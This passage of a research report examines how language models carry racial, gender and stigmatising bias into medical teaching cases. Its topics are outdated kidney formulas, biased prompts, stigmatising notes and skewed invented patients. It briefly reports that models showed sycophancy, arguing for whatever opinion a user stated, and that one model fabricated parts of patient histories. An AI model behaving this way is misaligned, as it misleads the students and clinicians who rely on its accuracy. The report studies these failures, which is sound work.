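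Critics also pointed out that race is a social category and that the studies behind the formulas had not recorded it consistently. Mohottige and colleagues report that the multiplier made estimates worse in African countries and substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of Europeans with African ancestry. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the multiplier captured something biological about Black people in general. Black Americans develop kidney failure at two to four times the rate of white Americans, so an error that makes their kidneys look healthier is dangerous.

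In 2021 Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, published a formula without race. They compared it with the old one in 4,050 people whose kidney function researchers had measured directly. The median errors were:

| Formula using creatinine | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
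| 2009, multiplier left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, no race term | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new formula was therefore no more accurate on this measure. It went from overestimating kidney function in Black patients to underestimating it by about the same amount, and it introduced an error for everyone else. An underestimate can lead to earlier diagnosis and treatment, but it can also lead doctors to avoid drugs that are unsafe for weak kidneys. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and narrowed the gap between the groups, but that test costs more and fewer laboratories offer it.

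Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, defends the old multiplier, arguing that it led to the same treatment for Black and other patients with the same measured kidney function. He also cites a projection that the new formula will remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million adults who are not Black. These are serious drawbacks of the new formula. But he assumes that a laboratory can sort patients into "Black" and "not Black" categories that mean the same thing everywhere, and the results from Africa and Europe are strong evidence against this.

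US medicine has moved away from using race to estimate kidney function. According to Charles, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology reviewed more than 20 approaches before recommending the 2021 formula. The transplant network also tried to repair past harm. Since January 2023, its policy has required hospitals to backdate the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old calculation had disadvantaged, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues found that over 21,000 candidates had their waiting times corrected by June 2025, typically by 1.7 years. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated with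 Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients* reports that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates.

### How old text stays in use

Publishers can't recall every printed chapter that contains the multiplier, and practice changed slowly. In March 2022, only 30.3% of the laboratories that answered a survey had adopted the new formula, according to the American Medical Association's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care*. A 2025 review, *Kidney function estimation equations*, still calls the older 2009 formula "presently recommended" by international guidelines.

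Suppose a teacher pastes a kidney chapter from 2015 into a prompt and asks for an exam question. The model writes about a 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 122. Following the chapter, it multiplies 55 by 1.159 to get 64, and its answer places him above the threshold for chronic kidney disease. The 2021 formula gives 59, which is below the threshold. The question matches the chapter, so a reviewer who checks it only against the chapter will approve it.

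A model can't reliably detect that the chapter is old unless the prompt includes its date. Software that splits books into passages for retrieval may drop the title page. It usually selects passages by how well they match the request, so a request for a case about a Black patient with kidney disease can easily retrieve an outdated paragraph about kidney function in Black patients. The model may also have learned both the old and current formulas in training, so it may use the old one even when no document is supplied.

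Patient records have the same problem, but it is harder to see. A note from 2018 may contain only the final number, 64, with no sign that it was multiplied. If the model builds a new case from that number and a current guideline, the case mixes two systems, and even a specialist could miss the mismatch.

As the 2025 review shows, the date alone doesn't determine which formula an item should use. The country also matters. *When equations disagree* reports that the 2021 formula performs less well for white Europeans, and that up to 29% of patients in its own cohort no longer met the criteria for chronic kidney disease after a switch from the 2009 version. A European school might therefore have good reasons not to adopt the American replacement, but it would still need to decide what to do about the multiplier. In the old formula, the multiplier is a separate last step that anyone can delete,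 but deleting it leads to the larger underestimate that Inker and colleagues measured in Black patients.

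## Does a model carry bias over from the documents and examples it is given?

A model does carry over bias from the material it is given, at least when it answers clinical questions. A single demeaning sentence in a patient's notes can change the treatment it recommends, and a few biased records in a prompt can bias its predictions. Very few experiments have covered teaching cases or exam questions, so the conclusion for teaching material is mostly inferred from these related tasks and from how models generate text.

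### Copying, imitation and recall

A model works out the probability of each next word from the whole prompt, so words already in the prompt become more likely in the output. Suppose a teacher asks for a vignette based on a record that reads "insists his pain is 10/10". The model would probably have written "rates his pain 10/10" without the record, as most exam questions do, but the record makes "insists" a likely choice. Such copying probably explains much of the Chinese exam project's output, where only 7.4% of the words in generated questions were new. A model can also carry over the same bias by paraphrasing. If it turns "insists" into "claims", a search for copied phrases will miss it.

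When a teacher gives a model a series of samples, the model tends to reproduce the patterns they share rather than a particular phrase, whether or not the teacher intended it to.

Recall can happen without any document. Training data often contains "Black" and "lung capacity" together in passages about adjusting results for race, so a prompt with both terms is likely to produce a sentence about race adjustment, even if the teacher supplied nothing on the subject. Documents can also trigger recall. If a chapter names a formula without stating it, the model may give an old version from its training data.

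### Four questions about tuberculosis

Imitation is easiest to follow in an invented example. A teacher in Britain wants new questions for a course on lung disease and puts four samples in the prompt:

- A 27-year-old Somali man has had a cough and night sweats for six weeks.
- A 41-year-old Somali woman has lost weight and is coughing up blood.
- A 35-year-old Somali man has a fever and fluid around one lung.
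- A 52-year-old Somali man has a shadow at the top of his right lung.

All four sample questions describe a Somali patient whose diagnosis is tuberculosis. The teacher took care to vary the age, the symptoms and to some extent the sex, but not the patient's origin. The prompt ends with "Write question 5", and the model begins "A 38-year-old". Without the samples, the next word would probably be "man" or "woman", but the samples make "Somali" clearly the most likely.

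A short calculation shows why four samples can be enough to establish a pattern. Suppose that either every patient in the series is Somali by design, or the series is mixed and 5% of its patients are Somali. The first explanation starts with a probability of only 1 in 1,000. Each Somali patient is 20 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second, so the probability of the first rises to about 2% after one sample, 29% after two, 89% after three and 99% after four. A model doesn't perform this calculation, but its training rewards predictions that behave similarly, because a list that has followed a pattern so far usually continues it.

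The likely result depends on what else the teacher specifies:

| The teacher asks for | The model still has to choose | Likely continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Question 5, with no further detail | Patient and disease | A Somali patient with tuberculosis |
| A question about asthma | Patient | A Somali patient with asthma |
| A question about a Somali woman | Disease | Tuberculosis |
| A question about a Welsh farmer | Disease | Tuberculosis, with less certainty |

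These predictions are untested. The request for a Somali woman is the most worrying because a teacher might make it to diversify the course but get another tuberculosis case. Replacing one sample with a Polish patient would show that the series isn't limited to Somali patients, but three of the four samples would still feature them. Adding a Somali patient with asthma would do more to break the link between Somali patients and tuberculosis.

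Developers also train chat models to follow instructions and avoid stereotypes, so a current model might vary the patient's origin without being told to. No published experiment appears to have tested this with medical samples.

### Experiments with slanted documents

The closest test of whether models imitate the examples they are given used school records. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) asked four models to predict whether American pupils had scored high or low in reading on the 2009 PISA exam, an international test of 15-year-olds. For each pupil, software retrieved the five most similar records from a collection and put them in the prompt as a guide. The researchers biased some of the records by marking every girl in them as a high scorer and every boy as a low scorer.

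The models' predictions generally became less fair as the share of unfair records rose, and 20% was enough to produce biased answers. At that share, a prompt's five records include one unfair record on average, and about a third of prompts include none (if retrieval favours neither kind), so a single unfair record can matter.

All four models also became less fair on this task when every record was genuine, but a real difference in scores could explain this. American girls outscored boys in reading that year, so a model that learned from accurate records would predict more high scores for girls without applying any stereotype beyond the data.

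In a second task in the same project, the models answered questions about people from different social groups, and the correct answer to some of these was "unknown". Even with fair documents in the prompt, GPT-4o and its smaller version became less fair on questions about age, gender and social class. Hu and colleagues think the documents made the models more confident, so they chose "unknown" less often. Similarly, when a model writes a case from a convincing record that doesn't say why a patient missed an appointment, it may supply a reason.

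Removing only the best-known biases didn't fully work either. GPT-4o became less fair on questions involving race when the documents about race were fair but those about nationality or sexual orientation were not. The smaller model showed a different pattern, so it would be risky to predict which biases spill over. Still, the GPT-4o result suggests that a school shouldn't screen its sources only for bias about race and sex. All of this work was non-medical, and the models are now more than two years old.

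In medicine, a patient's identity can also affect which documents the model receives. Ji, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, added race and gender labels to medical questions and compared the passages retrieved for each version. Without bias mitigation, the overlap was between 61% and 76%. For two sets of 15 passages, an overlap of 70% means that they share about 12 passages and each has about three that the other lacks. Any extra word changes a search a little, so the result would be easier to interpret alongside the overlap for a neutral word such as "tall".

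The same project reports that accuracy differed by up to 13 percentage points between groups on one set of questions, and the gap fell to 7 points when the system took a majority vote across the differently labelled versions. But the model got only 18.7% right, while guessing among four options would get 25%. Gaps between groups are hard to interpret when a system performs worse than chance. The finding about retrieval is more useful, because the search returned different passages whether or not the final answer was right.

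### Demeaning wording in patient notes

The strongest evidence of carry-over comes from clinical notes. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Experts wrote a neutral case for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain. The researchers then replaced up to 21 phrases or sentences with versions that doubted, blamed or demeaned the patient, but left the vital signs and test results unchanged. Each model had to choose one of four treatment plans. For sickle cell pain, these ranged from an anti-inflammatory injection to a large dose of a strong opioid.

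Stigmatising language moved all nine models towards less intensive treatment. One sentence was enough to shift their choices, and more sentences shifted them further. Wording that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms harmed treatment decisions most. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, which has no confirming blood test or scan, so the model must rely mostly on the patient's account.

Some of the replacements may have changed the facts as well as the tone. For example, "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" gives a doctor information that is missing from "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed." The scoring also treats more care as better care, which is debatable when the extra care is an MRI scan for knee arthritis. These objections weaken the claim that every shift was an error, but they don't explain why the shifts went in a consistent direction across nine models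 and four conditions.

Huang and colleagues measured clinical decisions, but their result also matters for exam questions, because these include a model answer. If a teacher asks for a question based on a note that expresses doubt about the patient, the note's wording may enter the vignette and may also weaken the treatment recommended in the answer. A reviewer who only deletes "insists" from the vignette would leave the weaker treatment in place.

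Another group examined the reasoning that models write out before answering. According to Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026), a news summary of an August 2026 preprint by Yang, Gu and others, the researchers ran 107 models on 35 tasks using real clinical data, for a total of 3,745 combinations of model and task. They then used software validated by a psychiatrist to search the reasoning for stigmatising terms.

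The study found at least some stigmatizing language in 84% of the combinations, but the average rates were low, at 2.35% for models designed to reason at length and 1.70% for the others. In about a fifth of the combinations (roughly 740), the model amplified the stigma in the original notes. An automatic search for terms may also flag a model that repeats a doctor's phrase in order to question it. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) likewise searched models' reasoning for stigma about mental illness, and argued that multiple-choice tests miss it. This reasoning can influence which details a model selects for an exam question, even if none of it appears in the finished question.

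The two projects on clinical notes seem to disagree about remedies, probably because they measured different things. Yesil Science reports that better prompts cut the rate of stigmatising terms by up to 92%. Huang and colleagues had models rewrite the notes neutrally before choosing a treatment, but this helped less than letting them reason for longer, which itself helped only partly. A prompt can reduce stigmatising terms in a model's writing without restoring the treatment that a neutral note would have led to.

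A model can also introduce bias when the record it is given has none, because it can add material of its own. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 real patient cases and asked for reports that predicted costs, time in hospital and survival. The models tended to project higher costs and longer stays for white patients. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, notes that GPT-3.5 also fabricated parts of patients' histories. The same review lists studies of other tasks that found little or no difference by race, including one of GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy.

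### What models recall without a document

In the best-known test of recall, *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Two physicians checked every answer for discredited claims about race, and a third settled disagreements.

Every model gave at least some race-based answers. When asked how to calculate kidney function, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race even though the question hadn't mentioned it. All four models made no race-based claims when asked a general question about lung capacity, but did when the question specified a Black man or woman. This is the clearest example of recall, because the question added only the patient's identity. Small changes in wording also affected the results. Bard responded when asked how to "estimate"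 kidney function but not when asked how to "calculate" it.

Other claims resembled those in the Pearson textbook. Bard suggested that some Black patients might not report pain because they saw it as weakness. All four models gave false information about racial differences in skin thickness, but all correctly rejected the claim that white people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that developers' later training may have corrected the most notorious falsehoods but not the more technical ones.

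The lung results also show how a model's recall lags behind medicine. GPT-4 stated in one answer that normal values for Black people were 10–15% lower. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) describes a 1990 survey in which nearly half of North American laboratories adjusted results by ethnicity, mostly by a fixed factor of 1.10 to 1.15. Those factors lower the expected values by about 9% to 13%, close to GPT-4's range. American and European lung societies recommended race-specific equations from 2005, and a race-averaged replacement appeared only in 2022. In 2023, most of a model's training text on the subject would therefore have given the older advice, as happens with any newly revised guideline.

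Later results are more mixed. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) tested two models from March 2024 on the statements and pain cases that Hoffman and colleagues had used with medical trainees. Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of the false statements, GPT-4 9% and the trainees 12%. The prompts included the age, sex and training year of a real trainee, so the models may partly have been imitating a trainee's beliefs. Neither model's pain ratings differed significantly by race overall, but Black patients were less likely to receive a high rating where false beliefs were more common.

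By late 2026, race and sex labels seemed to have little effect on how models assess pain. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models, some with several settings, on acute pain cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex. In the larger of its two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point out of ten. The results for opioid decisions were less conclusive, because the smaller study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

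Huang and colleagues also found that patients' demographic details mattered far less than stigmatising language. For clinical answers, the wording of a supplied document may now be a bigger risk than the patient's demographic details. But a model that treats Black and white patients alike can still have memorised an old formula, and pain cases wouldn't reveal it. They also don't test what happens when a model has to invent a patient. Docking, Li and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, looking for racial and gender stereotypes in 36,000 generated vignettes.

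### When the request itself contains the bias

A teacher can also introduce bias through an assumption in the request, and the model may accept it. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) lists six faults that reviewers should look for in medical answers, one of which is failing to challenge a biased premise. Its example is a question about heart disease in a person whom the user describes with a derogatory stereotype. An answer that lists the risk factors correctly is still at fault if it repeats the stereotype or leaves it unchallenged.

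Researchers tested Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, on several sets of questions they had collected, including 182 questions with hostile or slanted assumptions. When reviewers had a preference, they generally preferred its answers to those of its predecessor, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem. The test used clinical and consumer health questions and didn't ask the model to write a teaching case.

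Chang and colleagues tested the same weakness by asking for opposite conclusions. One prompt asked models to explain why puberty blockers are dangerous for a trans child, another why they are not dangerous, and a third asked neutrally about benefits and risks. They wanted to see whether models would look for reasons to support the user's stated opinion, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. Across all 38 prompts, reviewers judged 43–62% of answers inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and 47–65% when it didn't, depending on the model. The most common fault was inaccuracy, so the totals are a poor measure of bias alone, but the reviewers did see more severe bias when the prompt mentioned an identity.

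A model is probably even less likely to challenge a claim in a request for a teaching case than in a question. If told to "write a case showing why Filipino patients refuse pain relief," it can write the case without discussing whether the claim is true. The same applies if the claim comes from a retrieved textbook page and the teacher never sees it.

### Choosing and cleaning the sources

Copying can also help a school, because a model that follows a bad document should also follow a good one. The nearest evidence comes from a system that writes vignettes for testing other models. Fayyaz, Poulain and Beheshti (2024), in *Enabling Scalable Evaluation of Unfair Patterns in Medical LLMs*, retrieved full articles from the medical database PubMed Central and had a model write vignettes from them, citing its source for each one. Other software then checked each claim in the vignettes against the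 source and discarded any vignette with unsupported claims. In analytical tests and human ratings, this method produced more reliable vignettes than simply asking a model to write them.

This supports the use of chosen sources for generated cases, but it doesn't test whether those sources correct outdated racial claims. Researchers don't appear to have published an experiment in which they took a question that a model answers with an old race-based formula, added the current guideline and counted how often the answer changed. A school could run this experiment at low cost. Asking nine questions like those of Omiye and colleagues five times with the guideline and five times without would give a physician 90 answers to check.

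Selecting sources means deciding which document is authoritative on each topic and removing the ones it replaces. Removing an old chapter is safer than relying on the model to use the newer one. Some teaching documents also explain why a rule changed. *Reassessing the Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms*, a session for medical students, covers the implications of taking race out of the kidney formula. A source like this gives the model both the old rule and the objection to it, provided the software doesn't retrieve only the paragraph on the old rule.

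Every passage needs its own date. Before the software splits up a document, the school can set it to label each passage with the year, edition and country, so that these details reach the prompt. An editor can then search the collection for signs of retired formulas, such as "1.159" or "if African American", and check each result by hand. Deleting the results automatically would be a mistake, because some current calculators still include race. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that by May 2026 medical societies had removed race from standard tools for kidney function, lung function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. But two societies kept it in calculators for chest surgery and fracture risk, because they judged that removing it would reduce accuracy too much and be unfair to underserved groups.

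Editors should check old test results in the same way. Suppose a Black man can blow out 3.0 litres of air in one second, and the standard value for a white man of his age and height is 4.0. His result is 75% of normal. If the laboratory lowered the expected value by 12%, his record will show 85%. A vignette that quotes that figure will make his lungs look healthier than they are by the current method, so the editor should recalculate the percentage from the litres.

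The editor should check whether each identity detail in a record affects the answer to the question that the item will test, and can remove it from the source if it doesn't. Fayyaz and colleagues partly automated this check by using a large medical dictionary to look up whether a condition belongs to a category tied to a group, as pregnancy complications are tied to sex. A separate decision, made across the whole catalogue, is whether the finished case should mention an identity. The teacher can assign one deliberately instead of keeping whatever the record contained.

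Ji and colleagues' results suggest searching for documents by disease alone and adding the patient's identity afterwards, so that every version of a case draws on the same evidence. Fayyaz and colleagues built their vignettes in this order. The editor also has to look beyond explicit labels, because a name or mention of an interpreter can suggest a patient's background.

Removing labels won't remove doubt or blame, so someone also has to rewrite phrases such as "insists" and "failed to". Huang and colleagues tested each model on notes it had rewritten itself, because using a separate model would be impractical in a busy clinic. Their results are a reason not to leave the rewriting to the model that will write the case. A medical school preparing material weeks in advance has time to have a second model rewrite the note first and a person check the result against the original.

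## Which patients does a model invent when the prompt does not specify them?

When a teacher asks for "a case of tuberculosis" without supplying documents or sample cases, the model chooses the patient. Most people who generate teaching cases seem to work this way. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (2026), a review of 72 studies, reports that 59 gave the model only a prompt. A single case reveals little about which patients a model tends to invent, so researchers have generated thousands of cases and tallied the patients' characteristics.

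### GPT-4 and sarcoidosis

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) made the first large count of the patients a model invents, in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. They wrote ten prompts like an educator's requests, some for a case report and others for a one-line summary, all telling GPT-4 to include the patient's demographic details. They ran each prompt 100 times for each of 18 conditions, which gave 1,000 cases per condition, and compared the patients' race and gender with published US figures.

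The most striking result was for sarcoidosis, which is more common in women and in people of African ancestry. GPT-4 exaggerated both patterns. Of the 1,000 patients it generated, 966 were Black, 835 were female, 810 were both and nine were neither. At that rate, a teacher who asked for ten cases of sarcoidosis would have a 71% chance of getting ten Black patients.

Results were similar for other diseases with a known demographic pattern. When GPT-4 stated the patient's gender, women made up 97% of its rheumatoid arthritis cases and 96% of its multiple sclerosis cases. The model generally underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, except in hepatitis B and tuberculosis cases, where it overrepresented them. For conditions that affect men and women about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, it wrote about men much more often than women.

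The racial mix differed significantly from the US figures for all 18 conditions. The gender mix did too, except for prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia, which biology limits to one sex. The sizes of the gaps are more informative than their statistical significance, because the researchers chose a sample large enough to detect gaps of seven percentage points. In separate experiments on diagnosis and treatment, some of GPT-4's answers changed when Zack and colleagues changed only the patient's race or gender.

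### 36,000 cases from two reasoning models

By 2025, developers had released models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Docking and colleagues tested whether this made the invented patients more realistic. They adapted the GPT-4 experiment for two such models, o3-mini from OpenAI and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and told both that the patients were in the United States. Each model ran ten prompts 100 times for each of 18 conditions, producing 18,000 cases.

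For each group and condition, the researchers calculated misrepresentation by subtracting the group's share of real patients from its share of generated cases. In their example, 60% of generated HIV patients are Black, compared with 40% of real patients, so the misrepresentation is 60 − 40 = +20 points. A negative result means the group is underrepresented in the generated cases. The researchers treated a gap of more than 20 points as large enough to matter in practice, so the gap in the example is just too small to count. The threshold is arbitrary, but they reached the same conclusions with 10 and 30 points.

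| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions with at least one race more than 20 points off | 12 of 18 (67%) | 14 of 18 (78%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Conditions with gender more than 20 points off | 12 of 18 (67%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Median misrepresentation of Black patients | +15 | +44 | +31 |

The median of +44 means that in half of the conditions, o3-mini's share of Black patients was at least about 44 points too high. Black patients were most clearly overrepresented in diseases stereotypically associated with them, including sarcoidosis, lupus, pre-eclampsia and high blood pressure. The medians for the other groups were all negative. For White patients, the median was −8 points with o3-mini and −21 with DeepSeek-R1. For Hispanic patients, it was −14 and −9. The gaps also varied widely between diseases. DeepSeek-R1's gap for Asian patients had a median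 of only −4 points but ranged from −35 to +47.

Both models also included too few women in most conditions, with a median gap of −27 points for o3-mini and −23 for DeepSeek-R1. They consistently exaggerated the existing gender majority, whether male or female, so small male majorities probably often became large ones.

The cases varied in wording. Pairs of cases scored 0.35 on average on a measure of shared vocabulary that runs from 0 to 1, and fewer than one pair in a thousand were near-duplicates. A teacher who read five cases would therefore find five different stories and might not notice that they were all about the same kind of person.

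### Why the same kind of patient keeps appearing

Docking and colleagues suggest that the models may write about a prototypical patient each time instead of sampling from the people who have the disease. Suppose that 60% of people with a disease are women, and a teacher asks for a case in 100 separate conversations. Random sampling would give about 60 women and 40 men. But if the model writes about a typical patient each time, all 100 will be women. Choosing a woman is reasonable in each conversation, where the model can't see the other cases it has written.

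A less rigid model can still produce a large skew. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5 to 1. If training strengthens the model's preference for the more likely option enough to cube the odds, they become about 3.4 to 1, and 77 of the 100 patients are women. If training raises the odds to the tenth power, they become about 58 to 1, and 98 are women.

The user's settings probably contribute little. A setting called *temperature* determines whether the software follows the model's probabilities exactly (at one), always picks the most likely word (at zero) or does something in between. Zack and colleagues used 0.7, which would raise a 60% probability only to 64%. They also tried values from zero to one, and the results changed little. If GPT-4 had given women a probability of 60%, lowering the temperature from one to zero should have raised their share from 60% to 100%. The model's probabilities were therefore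 probably extreme before the software picked a word.

An experiment outside medicine shows how extreme such preferences can be. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, yet when asked to describe the distribution in a single answer, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. If the same is true of patients, a model could correctly state that many people with sarcoidosis are white and still almost never invent a white patient with the disease.

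Jang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Three smaller models they tested were all worse at sampling after this training than before it. In a fourth, for which the developer had released every intermediate version, the error grew at each stage. But the versions from before this training weren't reliable either, so it seems to amplify an existing tendency. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises one proposed reason, that the people who rate a model's answers during training prefer familiar text, which pushes the model towards safe, typical choices.

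The typical-patient explanation needs refining for race, because the patient people associate with a disease is not always the most common one. DeepSeek-R1's largest gap for Black patients was +81 points, which is possible only if Black people are at most 19% of real patients with that disease. Some other group must then be larger, so the model can't have been picking the largest group.

The model may have been picking the group with the highest *rate* of the disease, which is not always the group with the most patients. In a hypothetical country, 60% of people are white, 13% are Black and 27% belong to other groups. If a disease is twice as common in Black people as in everyone else, Black people will make up 23% of the patients and white people 53%. A model that has correctly learned that the disease is "more common in Black people", and therefore always writes about a Black patient, will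 overstate their share of patients by 77 percentage points.

DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning fits this account. Docking and colleagues read the reasoning behind 20 randomly chosen cases and found that the model used phrases such as "more prevalent in" when choosing a patient's demographics, but cited no figures. The researchers suggest that reasoning at length may worsen the skew because the model mentions the association before it chooses. That is plausible, but they read only 20 of 18,000 cases, all 20 from one model, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

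Few patients may have every typical feature, even when each feature is common. If 60% of patients are women, 60% are under 50 and 60% live in cities, and these features are independent, only 22% of patients have all three. A model that always picks the most common value for each feature will make nearly every patient a woman under 50 who lives in a city. This typical patient may be a sensible choice for a student's first case of a disease, but a model that always uses her will leave out most of the people who have it.

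### How well the figures hold up

The US baselines are less reliable than the precise gaps suggest. Zack and colleagues collected them from separate publications that measured different things, and Docking and colleagues reused them. The source for endocarditis, an infection of the heart valves, is a study of deaths, and the source for bacterial pneumonia covers only cases in which the infection had reached the blood. An error of a few points in a baseline wouldn't matter much for a gap of 44 points, but it could move a condition across the 20-point threshold.

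The 18 conditions are also not a representative sample of medical conditions, because Zack and colleagues deliberately included diseases with real or perceived links to particular groups. The experiment shows how models handle those diseases, so we can't conclude from it that two-thirds or more of all generated cases would be skewed.

Both projects treated Hispanic as a race and had no separate category for Native American, multiracial, nonbinary or transgender patients, so they couldn't measure whether the models left these people out. The review of 72 studies describes a project on cases about older patients that covered more groups and found few Indigenous or LGBTQIA+ patients.

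It is also uncertain whether reasoning models are worse than GPT-4. Docking and colleagues used published results for GPT-4 instead of running it themselves. Their prompts named the United States, which should if anything have brought the cases closer to US figures, and Zack and colleagues found that naming it made little difference for GPT-4. The comparison is therefore reasonable, but small differences in the table, such as 12 versus 14 conditions, are weak evidence. The rise in the median for Black patients from 15 to 44 points is harder to dismiss.

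In a comparison of two older models, the newer one did make smaller and less one-sided errors. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o each write 15,000 cases of 15 heart and blood vessel conditions, using prompts adapted from the original experiment. GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of the conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. For example, about half of real patients with heart failure are men, but 90% of GPT-4's were. GPT-4o still overrepresented men in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and overrepresented women in the other four, by an average of 17.

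None of these projects compared the models with human writers. A person writing a single case of sarcoidosis might also choose a Black woman, and nobody asked the models for a representative set. According to *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (2026), researchers rarely check whether a set of vignettes matches the population, even when they base the vignettes on real patients. The experiments show that generated cases are unrealistic as a group. A committee of doctors might do no better, though it can at least look at the cases it has already written.

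### Other countries

In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked each of three Chinese models (Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan) for 3,000 teaching cases on high blood pressure, diabetes and hepatitis B. They kept the 8,289 cases that were set in China and included all the required details. Besides sex and ethnicity, they recorded education, income and health insurance, and compared these with national surveys where they could.

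The models invented different kinds of patients. Men were 79% of Ernie's patients with high blood pressure, compared with 42% of real patients. Qwen wrote about ethnic minorities roughly twice as often as national figures would predict (20% of its high blood pressure cases instead of 10%), while Baichuan didn't write about a single minority patient with any of the three diseases. Among patients with high blood pressure, 80% of real patients have little education, compared with 91% of Ernie's and 18% of Qwen's. A school that switched models could therefore replace one skew with its opposite.

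These results are also hard to explain by prototypes alone. A typical Chinese patient with high blood pressure has little education, but Qwen usually wrote about more educated patients. Perhaps its training text came mostly from and about educated people, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, asked two small or older OpenAI models to generate 250 British patients each, without giving instructions about demographics. One group was 65% male and the other 93%. Neither included anyone under 25 or over 56, although 29% of people in England and Wales are under 25 and 24% are at least 60. One model's 250 patients had only nine different full names between them, and 186 were named John.

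The ethnicity estimates came from patients' names. For the model with more varied names, the estimated share of White British patients was 74.4%, the same as in the census. But the method found no Black or Asian patients, so the match on the largest group was misleading. The census is also an imperfect benchmark, because people who see a doctor are older on average than the general population. A benchmark based on people who see a doctor would make the absence of older patients look even worse.

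Naming a country can also introduce a new stereotype. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 that the request came from an educator in Canada or Norway, it generated substantially more white patients for most diseases, even though Canada is more diverse than the United States by the measure they cite. Sarcoidosis was an exception, and most of its patients were still Black.

### Newer models

OpenAI and DeepSeek have replaced the models that Docking and colleagues tested, and there is little evidence on newer ones. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (Xing and Gouliev, 2026) repeated the experiment with five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model generated 100 cases of each of ten diseases. For every disease, the racial mix in each model's cases differed significantly from the real one, although the instructions told the models to follow it.

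Xing and Gouliev report the skew as a chi-square statistic, which measures how far counts are from the expected counts. The averages ranged from 152 for GPT-4.1 to 211 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For comparison, the statistic would be 150 if all 100 patients came from a group that makes up 40% of real patients. The skew was therefore severe on average, though a few diseases with extreme values, such as prostate cancer, probably raised the averages a good deal.

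In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) tested four inexpensive models, including two from December 2025 (Google's Gemini-3-Flash and the Chinese model GLM-4.7). Keough gave each simulated patient an identity and had the models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as that patient, 28,800 times in all. Most responses were believable individually. Among patients with raised depression scores, 97% had low mood or loss of interest, as a diagnosis of depression requires. But average scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high on a 24-point scale for every group that Keough could compare with US survey data, and one set of 14,400 responses contained no severe cases.

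The prompts in this experiment assigned the identities, so the results can't show whom the models would have invented, and the questionnaires aren't teaching material. The results do suggest that newer models also favour a typical patient when they choose symptoms. A set of generated depression cases might include the right mix of people but no examples of severe depression for students to learn from.

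Nobody appears to have published a similar count of invented patients for the leading models of late 2026. Of the 72 studies in the review of generated teaching material, 40 used models from the GPT-4 family and only two used the GPT-5 family. Only four of the 72 ran statistical tests for bias, and 29 generated ten or fewer pieces of material, which is too few to reveal anything but an extreme skew. The skew probably hasn't disappeared, since it has shown up in models from several developers in two countries. But its size and direction have varied so much between models that we can't predict a current model's skew from the older figures.

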